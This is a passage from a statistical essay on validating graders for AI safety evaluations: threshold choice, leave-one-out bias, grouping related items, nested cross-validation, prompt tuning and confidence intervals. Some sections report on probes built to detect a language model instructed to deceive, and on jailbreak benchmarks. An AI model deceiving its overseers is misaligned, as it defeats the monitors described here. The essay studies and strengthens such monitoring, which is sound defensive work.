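On all 12 items, the threshold 0.50 has an F1 of 0.80 and 0.33 has an F1 of 0.77. Leaving out the negative at 0.45 removes one of the three false positives at 0.33 and raises its F1 to 0.83. The F1 at 0.50 stays the same because that threshold did not flag the item. So 0.33 is chosen for this round, and it wrongly flags the held-out item. The same happens when the negative at 0.40 is left out. In the other ten rounds, 0.50 is chosen. The pooled counts are 4 true positives, 3 false positives and 1 miss, which give an F1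 of 0.667, lower than either threshold's F1 on all 12 items.

In an extreme case, a useless grader gives every response the same score, and the labelled set has 50 failures and 50 negatives. Any threshold then flags either everything or nothing, and both options are 50% accurate. If the evaluator leaves out a failure, 49 failures and 50 negatives remain, so flagging nothing is more accurate on those items and the left-out failure is missed. Leaving out a negative favours flagging everything, which makes that negative a false positive. The leave-one-out accuracy is therefore 0%.

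Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias: removing an item always shifts the base rate of the remaining items away from that item's label, though only by 1/(N − 1). On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, leave-one-out gave logistic regression an average of 0.23. Random forests, which depend less on the base rate, scored 0.48. Smith and colleagues also found leave-one-out estimates too low in both of their clinical databases.

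Leaving an item out doesn't change a fixed grader's scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC. It can change the threshold, and therefore the grader's verdicts. The effect on F1 or accuracy should be small when one threshold is clearly the best, because removing a single item then never changes which threshold is chosen.

Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also dropping one randomly chosen item with the opposite label from the training set, which keeps the base rate the same in every round. Leaving out larger folds also works if every fold has exactly the same mix of labels. For choosing a threshold, repeated ten-fold cross-validation with folds matched in this way is simpler and holds out only a tenth of the labels in each round.

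### Matching the labels across folds

Stratification means dividing the failures and the negatives separately, so that each fold gets its share of both. With 20 failures in 200 items, each of ten folds would get two failures and 18 negatives. A random division would leave about one fold in ten with no failures. Sensitivity is undefined in such a fold, so a program that averages over folds has to skip the fold or assign it an arbitrary value.

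Pooling avoids the undefined value, but dividing the failures unevenly between folds is still a problem. When one fold takes five of the 20 failures, only 15 are left for choosing its threshold, and they make up a smaller share of the remaining items than usual. F1 depends on the base rate, so the chosen threshold may also shift.

When the class counts don't divide evenly among the folds, stratification is only approximate, and Austin and colleagues found that this leaves some of the bias in place. In their simulations, folds of five items worked well at a base rate of 20%, where each fold could have exactly one positive, but gave AUROCs that were too low at 10%. It helps to pick a K that divides both counts evenly. For example, the *JailbreakBench* set of 110 failures and 190 negatives splits exactly into ten folds of 11 and 19.

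### Keeping related items in one fold

Safety test sets often contain several versions of the same item, such as one harmful request in different wordings, the same prompt in two languages, or five responses sampled from one model. These versions tend to get similar scores from the grader and the same label from people. If some are used to choose a threshold and others to test it, the test items are not really new. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test items influences the choice they are supposed to test.

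Suppose a labelled set has eight failures and eight negatives. Four of the failures are rewordings of a single prompt, and they all score between 0.40 and 0.44. The other four come from four separate prompts and score above 0.70. Two negatives score 0.50 and 0.55, and the remaining six score below 0.30. The evaluator is choosing between thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65.

Suppose a stratified shuffle puts two of the rewordings in each fold, along with two of the other failures and one of the two higher-scoring negatives. The threshold selected on each fold is then 0.35, which is low enough to catch that fold's two rewordings, both scored just above 0.40. It also catches the two rewordings in the other fold, where it is tested. The pooled result is eight true positives, two false positives and an F1 of 0.89.

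Now the four rewordings stay together in one fold, and the other four failures go in the other. Nothing in the fold without the rewordings favours a threshold as low as 0.35, so choosing on that fold gives 0.65, which misses all four rewordings in the other. Choosing on the fold with the rewordings gives 0.35, which catches the four other failures with one false positive. Pooled F1 falls to 8/13, or 0.62.

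| | Rewordings in both folds | Rewordings in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds chosen | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| True positives | 8 | 4 |
| False positives | 2 | 1 |
| Misses | 0 | 4 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The right figure depends on what the grader will score next. The central principle of Baygin and colleagues' guide is that whatever will be new in use has to be new in the test. If the grader will only score further rewordings of these prompts, 0.89 is a fair estimate. If it will score responses to prompts nobody has labelled, the evaluator has to keep every item from a prompt in one fold, and 0.62 is the better estimate, though a very rough one because half the failures come from one prompt.

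A threshold is less exposed to leakage than a trained classifier, because leaked prompts can only pull it towards their scores, whereas a classifier with thousands of parameters can learn to recognise a particular prompt. Leakage mattered in the example because the rewordings made up half the failures and scored in a range where no other failure did. In a set with 100 prompts and two versions of each, the leak would probably be hard to detect.

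When grouping and stratification conflict, grouping should take priority, because splitting a prompt's responses across folds causes leakage even if the labels are perfectly balanced. The number of groups also limits the number of folds. If only four prompts produced failures, at most four folds can contain a failure. A jailbreak test built on 40 requests, like that of Timm and colleagues, can supply any number of responses to label, but they form at most 40 groups if responses are grouped by request.

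Choosing the group takes some thought because items can be related in more than one way. Responses to different requests may share a jailbreak template, and grouping by request leaves that template on both sides of the split. Near-duplicates can enter a set without a record of their source, so it helps to search for them before making the folds. Baygin and colleagues recommend running the test twice, once with items shuffled individually and once with groups intact. A marked drop in performance on the second run suggests that the first tested an easier problem.

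### Whose performance the result describes

In the 12-item example, the final threshold of 0.50 was chosen on all 12 items, so none were left to test it. The F1 of 0.727 came from two separate choices of threshold, each made using six items, and one of those choices also gave 0.50. Cross-validation therefore measures the procedure of taking the threshold with the highest F1 on a set of this kind, applied to fewer labels than the evaluator has.

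Cross-validation makes the performance estimate a little pessimistic because it chooses each threshold on only some of the labelled items, and thresholds chosen on fewer items tend to be worse. The effect is usually small with ten folds, which leave 90% of the labels for choosing each threshold, but larger with two folds, which leave only half.

The gap between the procedure's average performance and that of the one threshold it finally yields is harder to remove. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand, which matters to a user of that model, from the average error of models fitted by the same method to other datasets of the same size. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates this average error better than it estimates the error of the fitted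 model.

Suppose two teams measure the same inputs, but each collects its own outcomes, then fits a regression and cross-validates it. The proof implies that each team's cross-validation result is exactly as informative about the other team's model as about its own. The cross-validated error depends only on how far the outcomes fall from the fitted line, while the model's true error depends only on where the line is, and in this setting the two are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed. The same is true of a single split if the team refits the model on all the data afterwards.

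How much of this carries over to thresholds is uncertain. The theorem doesn't cover them, and Bates and colleagues find that the distinction matters mainly when there are many fitted parameters relative to the number of items. If the number of parameters stays fixed as the dataset grows, the difference between the two quantities shrinks faster than the noise in the estimate. A threshold is a single parameter, which is reassuring with a few thousand labels but less so with 100 labels and ten failures. Depression-screening samples of that size gave cut-offs from 2 to 21, and the procedure's average performance is the same whether a team ends up with 8 or 21.

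Evaluators can check for this problem by printing the threshold selected in each fold. If all ten thresholds fall between 0.48 and 0.52, the final threshold will almost certainly behave like the ones tested. If they range from 0.30 to 0.80, the cross-validated F1 is an average over quite different graders. However, the sets used to select the thresholds share most of their items, so agreement among the thresholds doesn't prove that a fresh labelled set would yield the same value.

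An evaluator who needs a figure for one particular threshold can use a single split, choosing the threshold on the first part and testing it on the second. The evaluator then uses that threshold without refitting it. This leaves fewer labels for choosing the threshold and fewer items for testing it, which is less of a problem with 2,000 labels than with 200.

### A study in which cross-validation changed almost nothing

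Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used cross-validation to check a threshold with a somewhat different purpose. In his system, a small, cheap language model decides whether a student's conversation with a chatbot satisfies a mathematics marking criterion, and states its confidence. If the confidence is below the threshold, a larger model decides instead, an arrangement called a cascade. Burleigh chose and tested the thresholds on the same 2,100 decisions, each labelled by three experts, then repeated the choice with five stratified folds to see how much the reuse had inflated the results.

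| Small model | Distinct confidence values | In-sample kappa | Five-fold kappa | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.048 |

Kappa rose slightly, by less than 0.005 in every case. The rise isn't evidence that optimism was negative, because the five-fold figures are averages over folds, and kappa, like F1, has a different value when averaged this way than when computed on the whole set at once. For the Gemini and GPT cascades, the threshold's standard deviation across folds was 0.00. If every fold chose the same threshold as the full set, the held-out verdicts were identical to the in-sample ones, and averaging accounts for the whole difference.

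The size of the set explains much of this stability. Each fold's threshold came from 1,680 decisions, about 420 positive. Suppose two equally accurate thresholds give different verdicts on 2% of the decisions. By the earlier reasoning, picking the one that scores higher would overstate accuracy by about 0.12 percentage points on 2,100 decisions, or roughly 0.003 of kappa at this base rate. On 100 decisions, the same 2% would overstate kappa by about 0.013.

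There were also few distinct thresholds to choose from. Burleigh tried 99, from 0.01 to 0.99, but the Gemini model produced only three different confidence values, so its thresholds could divide the decisions in at most four ways. The GPT model produced 36 values, which allow at most 37 divisions. Neighbouring thresholds were also nearly interchangeable, because moving the threshold changes a verdict only if the decision passes to the other model and the two models disagree about it.

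The selection rule also helped. It chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, or the threshold with the highest kappa if none qualified, as happened with Gemini. A rule that doesn't always take the highest kappa is less likely to select a threshold that scored well by chance.

Of the 1,200 conversations, 900 supplied two decisions each, and the paper describes folds stratified by label but doesn't mention keeping both decisions from a conversation in the same fold. With so few candidate thresholds, any leak between folds could hardly have changed the result. A more serious limit on reusing the thresholds is that all the decisions came from four mathematics problems, so a random shuffle would put every problem in every fold. Testing the cascade on an unfamiliar problem would mean leaving out one whole problem at a time, which would give only four results.

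## When the prompt or rubric is tuned as well

Evaluators usually choose the threshold last, after they have picked a grader model, worded its prompt and written a rubric. If the grader answers several questions about each response, they have also chosen a rule for combining the answers into one score. If the grader is a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, they have also chosen which of the model's layers it reads. Evaluators often make these choices by comparing options on the same labelled set that they later use to test the threshold.

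Some of these choices matter much more than others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception. Each probe learned to distinguish the activations of a model instructed to be honest from those of the same model instructed to deceive. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC between probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of which words in the response to read. An evaluator with few labels would do better to use them to compare instructions than to compare layers.

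### Cross-validating only the last step

Suppose an evaluator writes ten prompts and cross-validates the threshold for each on the same 100 items. Each result is fair on its own, because the evaluator never tests a threshold on items used to choose it. But the evaluator then keeps the prompt with the best result and reports that result. The reported figure is again too favourable, because the evaluator used all 100 items to choose the prompt.

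If the ten prompts are all 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the overstatement is about 6 points, as with the ten graders earlier. Prompts given to the same model tend to fail on the same items, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement is nearly 3 points. Switching to AUROC doesn't help, because choosing the prompt with the highest AUROC overstates its AUROC too.

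Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 20 samples in each of two classes. Each sample had 6,000 features, none of which differed between the classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. They tuned one type of classifier by ten-fold cross-validation and recorded the cross-validated error of the best setting, which was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For another type, which they tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation, this error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets.

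Those figures are probably far worse than an evaluator comparing ten prompts would see, because a classifier with 6,000 meaningless features has many more ways to fit noise. The bias may be negligible if only a few stable models are compared, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals. Testing three similar prompts on 1,000 items would come close to that situation, but testing thirty different rubrics on 80 items would not.

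### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation has two uses, choosing a model and assessing one. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first distinguishing them clearly. Nested cross-validation gives each use its own loop. For ten prompts, with five outer folds and four inner folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled items into five outer folds, keeping item groups together.
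2. Set one outer fold aside and use the other four as inner folds.
3. For each prompt, cross-validate the threshold across the four inner folds and pool the counts.
4. Keep the prompt with the best pooled result, and choose its threshold again on all four inner folds.
5. Apply that prompt and threshold to the outer fold set aside, and record the verdicts.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each outer fold, then pool the recorded verdicts.
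7. To get the grader for actual use, run steps 3 and 4 on all five folds.

In each outer round, step 3 takes 4 × 10 = 40 threshold searches and step 4 takes one more, so five rounds take 205. Step 7 adds 5 × 10 + 1 = 51, for a total of 256. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the total as K²C + K + 1 for K outer folds, K − 1 inner folds and C candidates.

Nested cross-validation is known for heavy computation because each of those 256 fits usually means training a model. For a grader with fixed prompts, each fit is only a search through stored scores. With 200 labelled items, the grader makes 2,000 calls, one for each item under each prompt, whether or not the evaluator nests the cross-validation. Labels are again the scarce resource. If 20 of the 200 items are failures, the inner loop chooses each threshold using 120 items, of which about 12 are failures.

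Nested cross-validation does take more computation if a program writes new prompts after reading labelled items. The program has to run again in every outer round, without access to the outer fold, and the grader has to score the items with each new prompt. If the program overfits the items it can see, it will return a worse prompt, but the result on the outer fold will reflect that, so the outer estimate stays fair however crude the search is.

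The following invented example uses three prompts that return only yes or no, so there is no threshold to fit. The table gives their errors on five folds of 20 items.

| Prompt | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 20 |

Prompt A makes the fewest errors across all five folds, so an evaluator who picks it on that basis would report an error rate of 16%. But when fold 1 is set aside, prompt B does best on the other four folds, with 14 errors against 15 each for A and C, and it then makes 4 errors on fold 1. When each of the other folds is set aside in turn, prompt A does best on the remaining four, and it makes 5, 3, 4 and 3 errors on the folds set aside. Nested cross-validation therefore gives a total of 19 errors, or 19%.

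The whole difference comes from fold 1. A's excellent result there helped it win overall, and the same result is counted again in the 16% used to estimate A's performance. Nested cross-validation prevents this double counting. As with a cross-validated threshold, the 19% describes the procedure rather than prompt A, so evaluators should also report which prompt won each round.

Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation brought the estimated error very close to the error on independent data, whether or not the classes really differed. In simulations by Tsamardinos and colleagues, it was almost unbiased at every sample size from 20 to 1,000. Reporting the best of many candidates overstated accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

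### Cheaper corrections

When each fit means training a model, researchers have good reason to look for something cheaper. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, estimate the bias from results that ordinary cross-validation has already produced. On each fold, they compare the error of the overall winner with the lowest error of any candidate on that fold. They average these gaps over the folds and add the average to the winner's error:

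corrected error = CV(θ̂) + (1/K) Σₖ [eₖ(θ̂) − eₖ(θ̂ₖ)]

θ̂ is the best candidate overall, θ̂ₖ is the best on fold k, and eₖ is the error rate on that fold. In the example, prompt A makes 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0 more errors than each fold's best prompt. That is four extra errors in 100 items, so the corrected error rate is 20%, close to the 19% from nested cross-validation.

The correction treats each fold as a small dataset and uses it to estimate how much the best-scoring candidate benefits from chance. It worked well on gene measurements from 128 patients, half used for tuning and half for testing. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%. The correction did worse in a simulation with 40 items, 1,000 meaningless features and ten folds of four items each. For one type of classifier, the lowest cross-validated error averaged 43%, and the correction raised it to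 58%, above the true error of 50%. With five larger folds, the corrected error was 52%.

Small folds are a problem because at least one candidate will probably do well on four items by luck. Tsamardinos and colleagues consider the extreme case of one-item folds, where some candidate nearly always gets the item right and the correction doubles the winner's error. In their simulations, the correction was too small with 20 or 40 items and too large with 60 or more, and they advise against using it.

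Their own alternative is to bootstrap the held-out predictions. The evaluator first records every candidate's cross-validated verdict on every item, then draws a random sample of items, with replacement, the same size as the original set. About 63% of the items will appear at least once. The evaluator picks the candidate that does best on the drawn items and tests it on the items not drawn. The estimate is the average test result over several hundred such draws.

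This method replays the choice between candidates, so it needs a fixed list of them. It can't replay how a person or program wrote a new prompt in response to particular items. Related items also have to enter or leave each draw together, for the same reason they have to share a fold.

In simulations by Tsamardinos and colleagues, the bootstrap gave more pessimistic accuracy estimates than nested cross-validation, by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.4 points in the worst case, with 20 items. They claim in their abstract that the bootstrap has less variance and less bias, but these results don't support the claim about bias. The spread of the bootstrap results also provides a confidence interval, but with 20 items these intervals were wider than necessary.

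For a grader with stored scores and a fixed list of prompts, I see little reason to prefer either shortcut, because nested cross-validation takes almost no extra computing time. I would also repeat the inner loop with different shuffles. When Tsamardinos and colleagues averaged ten repeats before choosing a model, their choice usually did at least as well on new data as one made from a single run, provided there were at least 40 items.

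### How much choosing a question is worth

The best evidence on graders comes from Guo and colleagues' tests of Jev on their benchmark collection, RLCDAlignBench. They tested whether carefully worded questions helped Jev rank responses better than one generic question asking whether the response shows a given behaviour. For each benchmark they had 15 to 40 ways of asking questions and combining the answers. Some asked directly about the labelled behaviour, some followed the benchmark's own rubric, and others split the judgement into several smaller questions.

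The team picked the best targeted option on half the items and measured its AUROC on the other half, to avoid rewarding an option that scored well by chance. They kept each group of items in the same half and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

On the held-out halves, the targeted questions beat the generic one by a median of 0.006 AUROC across 36 benchmarks. The 95% interval ran from −0.004 to 0.015, so the true gain could be zero. Choosing the targeted question on the same items used to measure its performance would have added a spurious 0.008 to the reported gain, more than doubling it.

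The comparison may be slightly unfair to the targeted questions. According to the main text, the generic result is the best of five ways of reading Jev's answer, chosen on the evaluation items themselves, which would inflate it a little. But according to a figure caption, both sides were chosen on one half and scored on the other. The gain is small in either case.

An inflation of 0.008 is also small for a choice among up to 40 options with roughly 80 items in each half (the benchmarks average about 160). This is probably because Jev gives similar answers to differently worded versions of the same question, so chance affects the options' scores in much the same way.

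How the answers were combined made a much larger difference. Rubrics that turned each answer into a yes or no at 0.5 before combining them did worse than the best direct question on nine of ten benchmarks, with a median loss of 0.137. Selection had an effect of 0.008, which can't explain a loss that large. Rounding probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same "yes" discards information needed for ranking.

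Natarajan and colleagues faced the same question when choosing between deception probes. They first picked the single probe that did best on 150 examples from three datasets, and excluded those examples from testing. That probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721 over ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for a standard probe. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797. This larger gain reflects both real differences between kinds of deception and luck.

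To see how stable the choice was, they split each dataset in half ten times, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. The chosen probe ranked first in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. Stability varied widely between datasets. The same probe came first every time on one dataset of instructed lies, while on another the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20.

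These ranks don't measure how much of the gain from 0.689 to 0.797 would remain on new items. The chosen probe's AUROC on the held-out half would measure that directly and would be a better figure to report than 0.797.

### Tuning on synthetic items

Evaluators with few labels may want to tune the prompt on synthetic items and save the human labels for testing. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tried this at RAND, a policy research organisation, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. GPT-4.1 wrote responses meant to deserve a particular score, and o4-mini graded them. The team kept a response only if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the response wasn't too similar to existing ones. An expert then checked the labels for errors. DSPy, a framework that optimises prompts automatically, searched for the wording with the smallest error on these items.

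The team then compared the optimised prompts with a plain rubric on human-graded items from four benchmarks, using five grader models. The optimised prompt had a larger error in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On HarmBench, which covers harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 0.098 to 0.469 of the scoring range, while the other four models' errors rose by 0.033 or less.

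Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may have overfitted the synthetic items, but they didn't test this. The optimised prompt might have suited those particular items by chance, and would then also do worse on fresh synthetic items. Or it might have suited synthetic items in general, which differ from real responses. Nested cross-validation on the synthetic set would detect only the first problem. Testing the prompt on both a fresh synthetic batch and the real items would distinguish the two.

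On a benchmark of DNA-ordering tasks, four models had exactly the same error, 0.188, with their optimised prompts. Overfitting would rarely produce such a match. The prompts may instead have led all four models to return the same scores regardless of the response.

Another of the team's methods divided the rubric into smaller criteria and tuned their weights by cross-validation on 85 synthetic items. It had a larger error than the plain rubric with all five models on the two benchmarks where the team tried it. Human labels are therefore still needed to choose a prompt, or at least to check that the tuned prompt does better than the untuned one.

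### Edits made by hand

Most prompt tuning is done by hand. An evaluator runs the grader, reads the responses it got wrong, adds a sentence to the prompt and runs it again. The cross-validation code treats the latest prompt as fixed and can't repeat these manual revisions inside each fold, so even nested cross-validation won't account for the optimism they introduce.

Revising a prompt after reading the grader's errors can inflate measured accuracy faster than comparing prompts without reading the errors. Suppose a grader is right on 80 of 100 items. The evaluator reads the 20 errors and adds instructions that fix five of them but don't change how the grader judges any other response. Accuracy on the set rises to 85%, while accuracy on new items stays at about 80%. If the instructions instead corrected a common mistake, such as treating all violent fiction as harmful, the improvement would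 carry over to new items, but the evaluator couldn't tell this from the 85% alone.

This also happens in published research. Varma and Simon describe how the inventors of one of the classifiers they studied chose its main setting by looking at both the cross-validated error and the test-set error. This made the test set part of the training process, even though the classifier was never trained on it.

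The simplest remedy is a sealed final set of labelled items, which the evaluator puts aside before writing the first prompt and uses only once, to test the finished grader. Tsamardinos and colleagues call a second, untouched set the simplest way to avoid selection bias in general. It also works for manual edits, because how the evaluator arrived at the prompt doesn't matter as long as the sealed items didn't influence it.

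When a labelled set has few failures, sealing part of it for a final test leaves too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. With 300 labelled items and 60 failures, sealing a third leaves 20 failures for the final test, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. The sealed items can also be used only once, so if the evaluator dislikes the result and edits the prompt again, the next version must be tested on new items.

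The evaluator can also label the final set after freezing the prompt and threshold. The prompt can't be tuned to these labels because they don't exist yet, and the evaluator can draw the items from the responses that the grader will score. If the labels already exist, a colleague can hold them and return only the overall result, which prevents the evaluator from writing instructions for individual errors. Repeated requests would still let the evaluator pick a version that scored well by chance, so the colleague should limit and count them.

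Evaluators who can't spare a sealed set can split the labelled items in half. They read errors and edit the prompt on one half, then freeze the prompt and cross-validate the threshold on the other. Ordinary cross-validation is enough there because the second half played no part in choosing the prompt. This holds only if nobody changes the prompt after seeing the result.

Keeping every version of the prompt and its scores also helps, because the evaluator can then report how many versions they tried and bootstrap the choice between them. The bootstrap corrects for picking the best version, but not for instructions written to fix errors on particular items, so the result would still be somewhat too favourable.

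## How uncertain a cross-validated result is

Cross-validation removes most of the bias of an in-sample result, but not the variance that comes from which responses a team happened to label. If a hundred teams each labelled 200 responses from the same source and cross-validated a threshold, their results would average out close to the true performance, but any one team's result could be far from it.

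In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) simulated laboratories that each cross-validated the same kind of classifier on their own data. The results centred on the true accuracy of about 90%. But with samples of 20, about half the laboratories could expect a result near 85%, and the other half could expect a result above 95%.

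For regression models, Bates and colleagues split the expected squared error of a cross-validated result into three parts:

expected squared error ≈ bias² + variance of the result + variance of the fitted model's true error

A cross-validated result for a threshold is biased because each fold chooses its threshold from fewer labels than the final choice uses. The result also varies with which items the team happened to label. A further error comes from the difference between the final threshold and a typical one.

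Bias is often a minor source of error in a cross-validated estimate. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 90 items each. The cross-validated error averaged 0.859, and the true error of the fitted models averaged 0.851. That gap was negligible compared with how much the cross-validated error varied from one dataset to the next.

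### Precision depends on the number of failures

Suppose a labelled set has 20 failures and 180 negatives, and the held-out verdicts flag 16 of the failures and 9 of the negatives. Accuracy is 93.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 96%. Sensitivity is 80%, with a much wider interval of 58% to 92%, because it is estimated from only the 20 failures. Labelling another 1,000 negatives would narrow the interval for specificity but not for sensitivity.

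These are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook interval for sensitivity is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of failures caught, n is the number of failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This formula is unreliable on small sets. If the grader catches all 20 failures, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, although 20 items are too few to show that the grader never misses. Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%.

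| Failures | Items needed at a 10% base rate | 95% interval if the grader catches 80% | 95% interval if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 20 | 200 | 58% to 92% | 84% to 100% |
| 50 | 500 | 67% to 89% | 93% to 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 74% to 85% | 98% to 100% |

With ten failures, an observed sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a grader that misses half of all failures and with one that misses about one in twenty. Halving the width of the interval around that estimate takes about four times as many failures.

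Wilson's formula assumes independent items and a single fixed threshold. Cross-validated verdicts come from several thresholds, and choosing them adds variation, so it's safer to treat these interval widths as a minimum.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured the error in cross-validated accuracy when a classifier is refitted in every fold. He generated two classes of artificial data, trained a classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. He repeated this 1,000 times at each sample size. By his rule of thumb, 90% of the errors fall within ±15 percentage points with 30 samples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000.

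Varoquaux repeated the experiment with an ideal classifier that learned nothing from the data, and the errors were about as wide. Fitting only a threshold, as most evaluators do, is therefore unlikely to avoid errors this large. With 100 samples and 75% accuracy, binomial sampling error alone is ±7 points. An evaluator with 100 labels should probably expect an error of 7 to 10 points for accuracy, and much more for sensitivity if few of the 100 are failures.

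Errors of this size also appeared in a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers scored each entry on 30 people and again on another 28, and Varoquaux found differences of roughly ±15 points between the two scores. Both scores are noisy, so the error in either one alone is smaller.

### Why the spread across folds misleads

People often compute the error bar on a cross-validated result by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. This would be right if each fold were a separate experiment.

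The results from different folds are not independent, because their thresholds are chosen on nearly the same items. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) points out that, with K folds, the training sets for any two test folds have K − 2 folds in common. With ten folds, each threshold is chosen on nine of them, and any two thresholds share eight. If the labelled set happens to make the threshold too high, it will be too high in nearly every fold, and the folds will agree with one another despite all being wrong in the same direction.

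Bates and colleagues give the variance of a cross-validated error rate on n items as

a₁/n + a₂(n/K − 1)/n + a₃(n − n/K)/n

Here a₁ is the variance of a single item's error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two items in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between the errors of two items in different folds. The usual error bar includes only the a₁ term. Suppose a grader is 80% accurate on 100 items in ten folds, so a₁ is 0.16, and both covariances are 0.001. The correlation between any two items' errors is then only 0.6%, but there are so many pairs that including the covariances raises the standard error from 4.0 to 5.1 percentage points.

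In an example from Bates and colleagues, a model with 1,000 features was fitted to 90 items, and confidence intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals had to be about 1.6 times wider to achieve the intended rate. A better calculation from the same fold scores can't fully correct this, because a single run of cross-validation provides no unbiased estimate of the variance, as Bates and colleagues note, citing a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet.

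The usual formula for the error bar understates the real error, and repeating the random split makes the understatement worse. In Varoquaux's simulations with 100 samples, the formula gave ±7.4 points for leave-one-out, when the real error was ±10.3. For 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the data, it gave ±2.0 points, when the real error was ±8.1. The formula treats 50 tests of 20 items as 1,000 separate items, but there are only 100.

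If the procedure would choose the same threshold on almost any labelled set, the verdicts are those of a fixed threshold and the covariances are close to zero. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that simple intervals become accurate in large samples if the fitting procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one item barely changes the result. So a Wilson interval on the pooled counts is a reasonable approximation when all the folds give the same threshold. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a method that lets the threshold vary.

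### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap does this by imitating the act of collecting a new labelled set. Related items also reduce the information in a set, so the evaluator should resample item groups instead of single items. For a set grouped by prompt:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Take every item that belongs to each drawn prompt, and take it twice if the prompt comes up twice.
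2. Run the full cross-validation on the drawn items, choosing a new threshold in every fold. Keep all copies of a prompt in the same fold.
3. Record the sensitivity, the specificity and the thresholds.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the recorded sensitivities estimates the standard error of the original one.

Step 2 keeps duplicates of an item from being used both to choose a threshold and to test it. Cai and colleagues found that careless splitting of bootstrap samples lowered the estimated error by 0.8 of its standard deviation. They fix this by splitting the original items first, then weighting each item by the number of times the bootstrap drew it. They resample single items, but the same fix works for whole groups.

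Most of the paper is about reducing the number of model fits, for example from 80,000 to 8,000. This reduction hardly matters when each fit is only a threshold search.

If the threshold was fixed in advance or chosen on separate items, the interval describes results at that threshold, so the evaluator should keep it and only recount the hits and misses in each resample. For a cross-validated result, the interval should also cover the choice of threshold, because another labelled set could have led to a different one. The evaluator should therefore repeat the threshold search in every resample. Resampling the stored held-out verdicts without a new search is quicker, but it leaves out this variation and makes the interval too narrow when the threshold is unstable.

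Grouping can widen the interval a lot. Suppose the 20 failures in the earlier example came from five prompts, with four responses each, and the grader caught all the responses to four prompts and none to the fifth. Sensitivity is still 80%, but the evidence is closer to 4 out of 5 than to 16 out of 20, and the Wilson interval for 4 out of 5 runs from 38% to 96%. In less extreme cases, n failures in groups of m carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, these 20 failures are equivalent to about eight independent ones.

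*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) shows that correlated data don't bias cross-validation if the held-out items are related to the training items in the same way as future items will be. Putting groups in the right folds can meet this condition, but a result from only five prompts is still uncertain because the sample is so small.

The bootstrap can only redraw data already in the set, so with five groups it tends to understate the uncertainty. If the grader caught every failure in the set at every plausible threshold, it will do so in every resample too, and the bootstrap will show no uncertainty. Wilson's formula is better in that case, with the number of groups as n if the items within a group nearly always get the same verdict.

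### A stable AUROC with an unstable threshold

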